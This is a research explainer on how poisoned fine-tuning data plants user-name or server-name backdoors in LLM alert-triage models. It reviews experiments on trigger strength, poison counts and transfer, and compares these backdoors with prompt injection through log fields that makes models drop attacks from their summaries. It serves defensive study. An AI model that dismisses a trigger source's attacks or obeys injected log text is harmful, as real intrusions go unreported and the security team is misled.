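The model handles Alice's attacks about equally badly in every row. Contrast examples, which are correctly labelled attacks by other users, mainly change how it handles everyone else's. Without them, it dismisses nearly half of other users' attacks, which a SOC would probably notice. With 150 of them, it dismisses 5% and looks like a good detector, although the exception for Alice remains.

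The trigger weight can also affect types of alert that weren't poisoned. Suppose the poisoned alerts all concern suspicious processes, and an intruder on Alice's account later sets off a login alert. If the model treats login alerts as a separate task, the weight *a* doesn't apply to them, but the trigger weight on Alice's name still does. Contrast examples raise the trigger weight from 0.48 to 0.86, so they could make the model dismiss more of Alice's alerts.

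This toy model leaves out most of what happens in a language model. It is given exactly two features, whereas a language model has to pick the name out of a text with many other features that might predict the label. It gives the name and the task equal strength. Its predictions aren't probabilities, its penalty of 10 is arbitrary, and it has no training steps, so it can't show what happens when training stops too early. It also ignores benign alerts. Most alerts about a real user are harmless and correctly labelled "benign", and these could also strengthen the link between the user's name and that label.

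### A user name as the trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, directly tested a user name as a trigger. To make the poisoned examples, they told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for prompts that gave one particular user name. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German words. For the clean examples, the same model continued sequences for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model with LoRA and asked each one ten everyday questions, such as how it was or whether it could tell a short story.

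A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German. A model trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean examples answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger name and to 0% of prompts with other names or none. The other names included two from the clean data and two that never appeared in training. The paper's title comes from this result, because diluting the poison made it stronger.

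The larger mixture also meant more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained another set of models on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps. Those models still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4%. When the team removed the names from all the data, German answers disappeared in all nine settings it tried, including some where the rate had been above 90% with names.

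The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate was again 0%. In another set of runs, replacing half of the lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to those instructions. A SOC therefore can't count on removing a backdoor by mixing unrelated text into its fine-tuning data while the contrast examples remain.

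Triage differs from this experiment in two ways. The number lists contained no German, whereas a mislabelled alert explicitly contains the wrong verdict. The team also tested its models on ordinary questions, whereas a triage model reads the same kind of text it was trained on. In the terms of the regression, the experiment measured something like *b*, and triage depends on *a* + *b*. The 0% for poisoned examples alone is therefore no reason to expect mislabelled alerts to be harmless without contrast examples, since the damage may just be more general.

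In another of the team's experiments, the poisoned examples were 600 requests for a bird species, with no hidden signal from a German-speaking model. Each request contained the trigger name and was answered with an American bird name that has fallen out of use since the 1830s. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered 8.1% of unrelated questions under that name in a 19th-century manner. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers that it had marked as 19th-century, from a second model in the same experiment, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

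### Mislabelled digits

An experiment with handwritten digits is closer to the case of mislabelled alerts, because its poisoned examples have wrong labels. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled "7". The fine-tuning data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Some versions included as many as 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, as contrast examples.

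| Test images that the classifier called "7" | No contrast examples | 9,000 contrast examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4, with the patch | almost all | almost all |
| Digits 0 to 4, without the patch | 83.5% | almost none |
| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, with the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first two rows match the regression's prediction for triage. The wrong labels took effect on the kind of digit the team had poisoned, with or without contrast examples. The classifier trained without contrast examples applied the rule to nearly every digit of that kind, while the one trained with them applied it only when the patch was present. An auditor who tested only unpatched digits would have rejected the classifier trained without contrast examples and passed the other.

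The last row shows that the effect spread to other kinds of input. The classifier had seen only correct labels for 5, 6, 8 and 9, but when the training data included contrast examples, the patch made it misread 60.5% of those digits. In triage, mislabelled process alerts would similarly lead the model to dismiss a user's login or network alerts. When the team replaced the contrast examples with 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell to 6.2%, which ruled out the amount of data as the cause. Every run also had the same number of training steps, so the classifier saw each poisoned digit about 38 times without contrast examples and only about 8 times with them.

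The comparison with triage is still loose. A white patch is a single fixed pattern, and the classifier is far smaller than a language model. None of these experiments involved training a language model on mislabelled security alerts.

### Why contrast examples help the backdoor

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a regression of the same form as the one above, which is a special case of theirs. They add two things. One is a similarity *q* between clean and poisoned examples, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The other is a separate penalty for each weight, since a name is a small part of a prompt and the task shapes all of it. Writing *λ* for the penalties, their trigger weight is

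*b* = 1 / (1 + *λ*(name)/*n*ₚ + *λ*(name)/(*λ*(task) + *q* *n*꜀)).

If the name's penalty is much larger than the task's, a regression on only poisoned examples puts nearly all the weight on the task. With penalties of 1,500 for the name and 50 for the task, 5,000 poisoned examples give a trigger weight of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The share of German answers rose similarly, from 0% to 72%, but this match is weak evidence because the team chose the penalties to illustrate the curves.

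Measurements of the models' internal activity offer some independent support. The team compared each fine-tuned model with the original and calculated how far its activity had moved in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. After training on poisoned examples alone, the activity had moved slightly towards German whatever the name, by 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names. After training on the mixture, it had moved 600 units with the trigger name, and its shift with other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. This is roughly what one would expect if poisoned examples alone link the trait to the task, and contrast examples link it to the name instead, but the team measured only one model of each kind.

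The team lists gaps in the account. Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, learned to answer the trigger name in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones, although the account predicts that poisoned examples alone should never teach the trait, however many there are. The account also leaves out the optimizer, the procedure that turns each loss into a change of weights. In the bird experiment, a simpler optimizer taught the model a weak version of the trait that appeared about equally with every name. The same data can therefore produce a targeted rule or a general one, depending on the training method.

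### A minimum number of poisoned examples

In the regression, the trigger weight cannot exceed 1/(1 + 10/*n*ₚ), however many contrast examples there are. This ceiling is 0.91 with 100 poisoned examples and 0.33 with five. Below some number of poisoned examples, then, adding clean data cannot produce a large trigger weight.

Clarke and colleagues found such a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones produced no German answers, while 500 produced them 18% of the time and 1,500 produced them 70% of the time. Gemma-3-4b needed a few thousand poisoned examples in a smaller training set. Both figures can vary. The minimum of about 500 applied to training in batches of 128 examples, and the team saw no effect from 500 poisoned examples with batches of 64 or fewer.

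Their explanation is that a batch needs to contain about one poisoned example on average for the attack to work. That explanation cannot be complete, because 1,500 poisoned examples still worked among 400,000 clean ones, when only about half the batches contained one. But it would explain why a small amount of poison sometimes has a weaker effect, rather than a stronger one, when there is more clean data.

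Repeated exposure to the same poisoned examples also matters. After one pass through 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples, the model answered in German 84% of the time. After ten passes through a tenth of that data, it did so between 72% and 77% of the time. A team that trains for many passes on a small set of alerts may therefore give each wrong label several times the influence it would have in a single pass.

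### Number or share

The OATML study, whose first author is Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Security Institute, provides the best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. It covers both fine-tuning and training from scratch. In one series of experiments, the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a certain phrase followed a question. The training sets held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs. Ninety pairs are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

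Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the number of poisoned pairs needed more than a hundredfold increase in data did. On sets of 1,000 pairs, poisoning GPT-3.5 took 20 pairs at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The "constant" number therefore applies only to a given way of training.

In another series of runs, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. With 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, one model complied with 96% of the harmful requests that carried the trigger and none that lacked it. The team again varied the amount of other data widely, with little effect, but all of the extra data was harmless and unrelated to the task. The number of contrast examples, which are harmful requests without the trigger that the model should refuse, always equalled the number of poisoned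 ones. These runs therefore show that unrelated data does little to weaken a backdoor, but not what a shortage of contrast examples would do. The number of contrast examples did vary in the German runs, where ordinary English answers to ordinary questions fill that role.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that make hidden tool calls after a trigger, also found that the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it took many more of them. Its 161 fine-tuning runs used Qwen3-4B, the same size and family as one of the two models in the Alice experiment, and combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 benign ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up nearly half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. There was no steady trend as the poisoned share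 rose. As in the digit experiment, the benign data kept the behaviour from appearing without the trigger.

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was also enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, regardless of the size of its training set.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted to give a model a general liking for something, such as Catholicism, that needed no trigger. To make the poisoned examples, they had a model instructed to love the target write short answers to ordinary requests, then filtered out open references to it. They tested the fine-tuned model by asking it to name its favourites. With the poisoned share held at 40%, a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well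 as one with 4,000 and 6,000.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because clean data has a different effect in each. In Draganov and colleagues' setting, every clean example is an ordinary answer in a situation where the planted liking is also meant to show, so it counteracts the poison. In a backdoor experiment, clean examples lack the trigger, so they teach the model how to behave without it but don't change how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

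The ridge regression reproduces both patterns. Without a trigger it has only the task weight, which comes to

*a* = *n*ₚ / (*n*ₚ + *n*꜀ + 10).

This is almost exactly the poisoned share, and both of the sets above give 0.40. With a trigger and plenty of contrast examples, the trigger weight approaches 1/(1 + 10/*n*ₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This explanation fits the published results, but none of these studies was designed to test it. The planted behaviours also differ in other ways. For example, a preference that a model must learn from the wording of short answers is a weaker signal than an answer in the wrong language.

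### What this means for a set of about 1,000 alerts

The studies suggest very different numbers for a fine-tuning set the size of the one in the Alice experiment:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | As a share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OATML, GPT-3.5 Turbo | German answers after a trigger | 50 to 90 for 80% success | 5% to 9% |
| OATML, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers after a trigger | 100 gave 96% success | 10% |
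| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | German answers to one name, from number lists | about 500 at least | 50% |
| *SilentCall*, Qwen3-4B | Hidden tool calls after a trigger | none below 750 | 75% or more |
| Draganov and colleagues, Gemma 3 | A general liking, no trigger | no fixed number | depends on the share |

Triage probably belongs near the top of the table, because the wrong answer is a single token, the poisoned alerts show it openly, and the loss is computed only on that token. Teaching a model to make a hidden tool call, or to speak German by training it on lists of numbers, requires a larger change. If so, the roughly 90 mislabelled alerts in the Alice training data could have been enough to teach a targeted rule. But *SilentCall* reports a much higher figure for nearly the same model as one of Karlsen and Eilertsen's, so the table doesn't settle the question. The one experiment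 by Clarke and colleagues with a training set of this size is also a reason for caution. A fifth of its 970 examples were poisoned with answers that gamed a scoring rule, and the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions only to 15.7%, from 4.3% in the untrained model.

For someone deciding whether a set of 1,000 alerts is safe to train on, the low figures matter more than the high ones. A few dozen wrong labels about one source may be enough to teach the model a rule about that source, and enlarging the set to 100,000 alerts would not by itself make those labels harmless.

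The result from Draganov and colleagues applies to a different kind of mistake. If tired analysts close a whole class of alerts unread, whoever the user is, the wrong labels have no trigger, and correct labels on the same class of alert directly counteract them. The share of wrong labels then matters, and more careful labelling helps everywhere. If the analysts do this only for one noisy server, the server's name separates the wrong labels from the right ones, and careful labelling of alerts from other machines no longer corrects them.

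A real source, such as a user or server in a SOC, also differs from the triggers in most of these experiments because it may have a history of correctly labelled attacks. OATML's trigger was a phrase that ordinary data would hardly ever contain, so no clean example contradicted it. In the regression, adding 850 correctly labelled attacks from other users to the original 150 leaves the predicted dismissal of Alice's attacks at 0.91. Adding just 20 correctly labelled attacks from Alice lowers it to 0.77, and adding 100 lowers it to 0.48. Percentages therefore matter again, but as the share of a source's own attack alerts that have the wrong label. A SOC has recorded few or no real attacks for most employees, so a handful of mislabelled alerts can make up the whole record.

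## When the trigger takes effect in a running investigator

A model that has learned to dismiss Alice's attacks does no harm until a SOC puts it to work. For the planted bias to close a real alert there, five conditions must all hold:

1. The field with the trigger reaches the model.
2. The trigger looks enough like it did in the training examples.
3. The rest of the prompt looks enough like the training examples.
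4. The biased model's verdict decides what happens to the alert.
5. No rule sends the alert to a person first.

The Alice experiment met the first three conditions by design, since its training and test alerts had the same fields in the same layout. It had no surrounding pipeline, so it couldn't test the last two. Studies of other tasks have measured how much the second and third matter. The rest is mostly inference from how such software works.

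### Whether the name reaches the model

The software that builds the prompt may leave out the user field or replace each name with a code, such as "user 17". The prompt then lacks the name that the model learned to link to the label, so the trigger should have no effect. This is an inference that Karlsen and Eilertsen did not test.

The closest measurement comes from speech recognition. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech models to write a false transcript whenever one particular person spoke. OpenAI's Whisper-medium wrote false transcripts for 90.2% of that person's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies lowered the rate for the target speaker to 53.2%, with very large differences between training runs. Voice anonymisation also lowered that rate, but an attacker who adapted to the anonymisation overcame this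 defence.

If the SOC replaces user names with codes, and Alice is "user 17" in both the training data and the live alerts, "user 17" becomes the trigger. The SOC would need to assign new codes for each investigation and keep them the same within it, so that the model can still follow one user through several logs.

Names also turn up in file paths, command lines and email addresses, and an investigator with search tools may get the name back in its results. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in coding agents, using a trigger that always arrived in a tool's output. A pipeline that hides names therefore has to do so in search results too. The investigator then loses some context, since it can't tell that Alice is an administrator who runs such tools every week. The pipeline could pass on her role instead, but a role that only one person holds identifies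 that person just as a name would.

### How closely the name has to match

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, measured how a trigger weakens when its wording changes. Theirs was a two-word name, which they put into 150 mislabelled examples across five text-classification tasks. They then tested Llama 3.2 3B on tasks it had not trained on:

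| Text added to the test input | Share given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| The full name | 86.8% |
| The name with one word inserted | 74.3% |
| The name with two words inserted | 50.0% |
| The name with 20 words inserted | 43.7% |
| First word only | 42.7% |
| Second word only | 40.8% |
| A different two-word name | about 20% |

Measured against the model's ordinary error rate in the last row, half the name still had about a third of the full name's effect. A SIEM may record one person under a display name, a login, an email address and a numeric identifier. If the poisoned examples used the display name, a login that contains part of it might sometimes trigger the bias and a numeric identifier probably never would, but nobody has measured this on logs.

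The evidence is mixed on whether the trigger's position matters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that position and exact wording made little difference in two 7-billion-parameter chat models. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), a trigger restored text that a model had been made to forget, but the trigger was weaker when a few irrelevant words came before it. That attack relied on how models treat the first few tokens of a prompt, so the result may not apply to a name in the middle of an alert.

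A trigger can also be a whole class of names, which is different from a trigger word spreading to related words. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The model did so for 95.5% of prompts with women's names from the training data, 95.1% of those with new women's names, and none of those with men's names or no name. A triage model might similarly learn a naming convention as a trigger, such as the prefix a company gives its service accounts, and dismiss attacks on accounts that the poisoned data never mentioned.

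### Whether the prompt resembles the training data

Syros and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to run a harmful command after reading a trigger. With about 600 poisoned examples and 2,400 clean ones, the attack worked in 86–100% of tests on tasks like those in training, but in only 33–63% of tests on unfamiliar software projects. Doubling the number of poisoned examples raised the success rate on unfamiliar projects to 84–95%. With 240 or fewer, the attack sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never on unfamiliar projects.

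Changing the agent software had a similar effect. The smaller model ran the command 97% of the time in the program that had produced its training examples, 74% in a second program and 37% in a third. For the larger model, the rates were 91%, 77% and 63%. The team could also tie the backdoor to one program's list of tools, and the backdoor then never activated unless the right tool was on the list. A SOC could therefore miss a backdoor if it tests a downloaded model outside the pipeline where the model will run.

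The training format can become a trigger without anyone planning it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On plain questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code template like the training data, the rate was 22.3%.

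For triage, these results suggest that a model someone else poisoned may lose part of its bias when a SOC runs it with a different prompt and fields. A SOC that fine-tunes on its own alerts doesn't get this protection, because it normally trains on the same template it uses live. Wrong labels in its own data therefore meet the third condition automatically.

### From a single label to an agent with tools

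The effect of a biased verdict on the outcome depends partly on the investigator's design. In a label-only model, the bias acts directly on the single output token. Training raises that token's probability, so a planted dismissal may well pass the confidence threshold for automatic closing. Karlsen and Eilertsen report no probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show how confident the model was in its wrong verdicts.

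A model that reasons before answering may notice that the evidence contradicts the answer the trigger favors. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples whose reasoning drifted to a different problem. At the highest dose, the reasoning went astray in 63.75% of tests but the final answer in only 14%. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the training examples kept their correct answers, while poisoned triage data contains wrong ones.

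The reasoning may be wrong as well. If the label is wrong, a self-training stage like CrowdStrike's would select arguments for dismissing a real attack. The reasoning in poisoned examples can also greatly affect whether the poisoning works. When Syros and colleagues removed the passages that mentioned the trigger and the command, the attack's success rate on the smaller model fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for unfamiliar projects. Those passages named the trigger openly, though, whereas a triage model would probably cite harmless-looking evidence. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes how a trigger can also make a model skip its reasoning altogether, but a SOC can easily refuse any verdict that comes without reasoning.

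An agent that searches for evidence can be biased in what it looks for as well as in what it concludes. Tsegai and colleagues tested a ReAct agent, which chooses each search after reading the last result. Without any planted bias, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned records, compared with 30.3% otherwise. This suggests that a small change in how an agent searches could be enough to cause false dismissals. An agent that searched badly for one user's activity might therefore close that user's alerts without any bias in the verdict itself, though nobody has tested this.

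Asking the same agent to check its own work did not help. In one self-review design, the model corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, where it wrote and answered questions to check its work, it corrected 25 and changed 132 right ones to wrong.

### An investigator, a reviewer and a judge

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues responded to these failures with AIDA, the three-role arrangement that cut GPT-4.1's false-dismissal rate to 3.1%. The investigator requests up to five searches, which an ordinary program runs and records in a shared log. The investigator then gives a verdict and cites its evidence. The reviewer sees the verdict and evidence but not the reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The judge either decides or orders another round, with a maximum of three rounds. It can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the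 activity was harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

The arrangement missed seven attack alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the simplest design. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and the arrangement caught one of the five that didn't. In a second simulated company, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

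The team also removed roles one at a time, on a smaller set with 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Roles | Attack alerts caught | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 50 | 5 |
| Investigator and reviewer | 51 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

On this set, the extra roles mainly reduced false alarms. The investigating role alone caught as many attacks as all the roles together, so most of the improvement over the earlier designs seems to come from how that role gathers evidence and commits to a verdict.

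The main run shows the same pattern. The judge overruled the investigating role on 31 of 1,247 alerts, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the investigating role had wanted to escalate. It never turned a dismissal into an escalation, so the investigating role had proposed to dismiss all seven of the missed attacks, and the reviewer had raised at most a weak objection. Some of these attacks were hard cases, including three whose log lines also occurred in harmless activity. The study can't show what a sound reviewer would do about an alert that names a password-stealing tool, but it contains no example of the review catching a mistaken dismissal.

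The underlying model also matters. Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 in all three roles, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attacks. One of the models in the Alice experiment was of the same size and family as Llama 3.1 8B.

### Whether three roles can share one bias

If three reviewers each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attack 0.8% of the time. But if one poisoned model plays all three roles, Alice's name appears in every prompt and may push all three verdicts the same way. In the worst case, they miss her attacks every time, and their agreement makes the dismissal look well supported.

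The judge matters most because it makes the final decision. The 31 reversals show that it sometimes closes alerts that the investigating role would escalate. A biased judge could also close alerts about Alice's real attacks, even if the other two roles used clean models.

Research on language models as judges gives some reason to expect shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) summarises Kohli's (2026) finding that a panel of nine judges provided about as much independent information as two. Discussion may not fix this, since debate among several models sharply amplified their existing biases in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025). Judge models can also be poisoned. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues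 (2025) poisoned 1% of a judge model's training data and tripled the score it gave to the attacker's answers.

No published study appears to have put a poisoned model into all the roles of a triage investigator. Tsegai and colleagues used one untuned model throughout each run. Their closest case is the attack that AIDA missed in the second company. A search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed based on that incomplete evidence.

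The bias might also weaken between roles. The reviewer and the judge read a proposed verdict and a list of evidence, which look quite different from a labelled alert, so the third condition may fail for them. A team that doesn't want to rely on this can fine-tune only the investigating role and use another developer's model as the judge.

### A rule that comes before the model

A SOC can require that a person review certain alerts regardless of the model's verdict, such as any alert for a password-stealing tool on a server. If ordinary code applies the rule to the sensor's original record, a bias in the model's weights can't change which alerts the rule selects. This follows from the design, but no study has measured how many of the dismissals an attacker trained into the model such rules would catch. A rule based on a severity score set by the model offers much less protection, because the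 bias can lower the score.

### Misleading an unaltered model through its logs

An unpoisoned model can still dismiss an attack because of text in the alert. In prompt injection, someone writes text that the model treats as an instruction or as trusted information. This is easy to do through logs because attackers choose many of the values a SOC records, including web addresses, browser names and the user names they try at a login page.

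In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how injected text in logs affects GPT-4o-mini. They combined four kinds of injected text, three tasks and four levels of defence into 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 synthetic logs, 120 of them malicious, and each malicious log carried injected text in one field. An injection succeeded if the model labelled the log benign, left out or played down the attack in its summary, or advised against acting.

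Two kinds of text had little or no effect. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, and in the other tasks they worked at most 15% of the time. Text disguised as encoded data never worked at all. The other two kinds were false claims of authority and imitations of the system's own formatting:

| Injected text and task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked and filtered | Marked, with fixed answer forms |
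|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, labelling | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, advice | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated format, labelling | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated format, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated format, advice | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that the attack's average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answer forms. These averages include two kinds of text that hardly worked, which a capable attacker would avoid. For the two kinds in the table, the average is about 51% without a defence and 24% with fixed answer forms.

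Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, and a simple check would often miss the corruption. With the imitated format and no defence, the model never explicitly called the log benign, but 96% of its summaries omitted the attack, played it down or suggested that no action was needed. This is a risk for investigators that pass a summary from one call to the next, as in the design by Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov.

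The published tables include no run on the same logs without injected text. The runs with disguised text partly make up for this, because the model recognised all 120 attacks in them. The study covers one older model and synthetic logs, so the rates may differ for current models. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier research, predicted 92% success for the blunt orders that never changed a label, so teams need to test the actual model they use.

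### How the two attacks differ

| | Trained-in trigger | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Access before the attack | Influence over the training labels or over the model the SOC downloads | None, if a public service logs what outsiders send |
| Action during the attack | Work from the source the model has learned to dismiss | Get text into the logs that the model reads |
| How long the effect lasts | Until the team repairs or replaces the model | As long as the text is in the prompt |
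| Checking training data and model origin | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Marking or filtering instructions in fields | Doesn't help | Helps in part |
| Replacing user names with new codes | Helps if it covers every field | Helps only in the user-name field |
| Rules applied before the model | Help | Help if they don't rely on text the attacker wrote |

Marking fields as untrusted does nothing against a trained-in trigger because a user name isn't an instruction. The model correctly reads Alice's name as a normal part of the alert and still gives the wrong verdict. A swap test, which gives the model the same alert with only the source changed, can reveal such a trigger but would usually miss an injection, since the injected text stays in the alert. A second opinion from an unrelated model also works better against a trained-in trigger than against an injection, because the second model is unlikely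 to have learned the same rule about Alice but would read the same injected text.

Further training on clean data does not reliably stop a trained-in trigger from working. It removed the backdoor from Krčo and colleagues' speech model, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier study of agents, BadAgent, in which the attack generally still worked more than 90% of the time after such training.

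## Where biased examples enter, and what to check at each point

Further training may not remove a planted rule, so a SOC does better to keep wrong labels from reaching the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with Australian, US and other agencies in March 2026, prevention often works better than detection for data risks. Wrong labels can come with a downloaded model, in another organisation's data, from the SOC's own past verdicts, or from someone who can edit the training set.

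### A fine-tuned model from a public hub

An attacker can publish a poisoned triage model on a hub like Hugging Face without access to the SOC. They need only an account on the hub and a benchmark score that persuades the SOC to choose the model. An attacker who doesn't know the SOC's employees would also need a trigger that appears in its logs without the attacker's help, so default account names are more suspect as possible triggers here than the names of individual staff.

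The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. NCSC-NZ recommends both but warns that they don't cover changes made before publication, so a model that its publisher poisoned before uploading would pass both checks. Hashes still help a team confirm that the model in production is the one it tested. NCSC-NZ also recommends keeping a registry of approved versions.

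Documents about the training data cover an earlier stage. An AI bill of materials lists a model's data sources and known limitations. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other US, Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies, suggests requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's data is free from known compromise. Such a certificate has some value from an established company that would have to answer for a false statement, but very little from an anonymous account. Even an honest supplier's certificate does not rule out poisoning that the supplier has not detected.

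Malware scanning can find malicious code in a model's files, but not a bias learned from mislabelled alerts, because the weights of a poisoned model are ordinary numbers. In November 2026 the security firm malspark reported five malicious models on Hugging Face, which users had downloaded 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two carried hidden Windows malware. The other three misused the chat template, a small script that formats every prompt, to make coding agents download and run a program. Those three had "cyber" in their names, so the publisher may have been aiming at security staff. A file scan can find such tampering if it covers the template as well as the weights.

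A SOC can avoid fine-tuned models from strangers by getting a base model from its original developer and fine-tuning it in-house. This doesn't remove all the risk. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning cites research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning. But the SOC can at least read the examples it adds.

### A shared or purchased data set

The seller of a data set can poison it, and so can anyone who contributes to it or gains control of where it is stored. Some huge public collections of images and text are only lists of web links, so their content can change after the list is published. NSA estimates that an attacker could buy enough expired web domains to poison many such collections for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60. Labelled alerts would more often come as a file, and altering that file takes access to the supplier's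 systems or a contribution that the supplier accepts.

The buyer can compare the file's hash with the supplier's, keep the file on an isolated system during testing, and sign the accepted copy. These steps don't correct labels that were already wrong when the file was published. Relabelling a random sample finds frequent errors but easily misses rare ones. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 200 contains two of them on average and none 13% of the time. Even when a reviewer finds two wrong labels, they look like normal mistakes.

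Before training, the buyer can replace every user and host name in purchased alerts with a new random code for each alert. The supplier's employees don't work for the buyer, so the model loses nothing useful by not seeing their names. This step removes triggers hidden in those names, but a trigger in another field, such as a file path, would remain.

NCSC-NZ also describes training separate models on different data sets and comparing their answers. Whether this reveals poisoning depends on how the team divides the data. If it splits a set with 100 poisoned alerts at random into ten parts, each part gets about ten of them, and all ten models may learn some of the bias. If it splits the data by supplier, poisoned alerts from one supplier reach only one model, whose verdicts on the affected source should then differ from the others'.

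### Past verdicts reused as labels

The easiest labels for a SOC to obtain are its own records of which alerts analysts closed and which they escalated. These labels can be wrong even if no one has tampered with them. Suppose a backup server sets off the same rule every night, and after a few weeks analysts close its alerts unread. In a year it produces 400 alerts, of which 396 are harmless and four are caused by an intruder. All 400 enter the training set as benign. The labels are 99% correct, but all four of the intruder's alerts are mislabeled, so the model can learn to treat every alert from that server as benign.

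In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem they call imperfect curation, in which, for example, a company with no bad intentions fine-tunes a model on news articles that happen to lean one way. To simulate this, they built sets of 5,000 examples in which up to 2% were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden and the rest were passages from books. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored almost the maximum for bias. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini but did not block these two. Content screening is even less likely to help with triage data, since a mislabelled alert contains nothing offensive.

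An outsider can also influence past verdicts without accessing the database, because analysts label the activity the outsider causes. NIST describes an attack that works this way against detectors in industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data, so an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can make the detector miss a real attack later.

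Reusing a model's verdicts as labels is riskier still. In one of Canale's tests, the language model closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. A team that trained its next model on those verdicts would mislabel 36–53% of these alerts. Few people reread closed alerts, so most of the errors would probably stay in the data. NSA recommends that organisations protect user feedback to the same standard as training data, and a model's verdicts need at least as much care.

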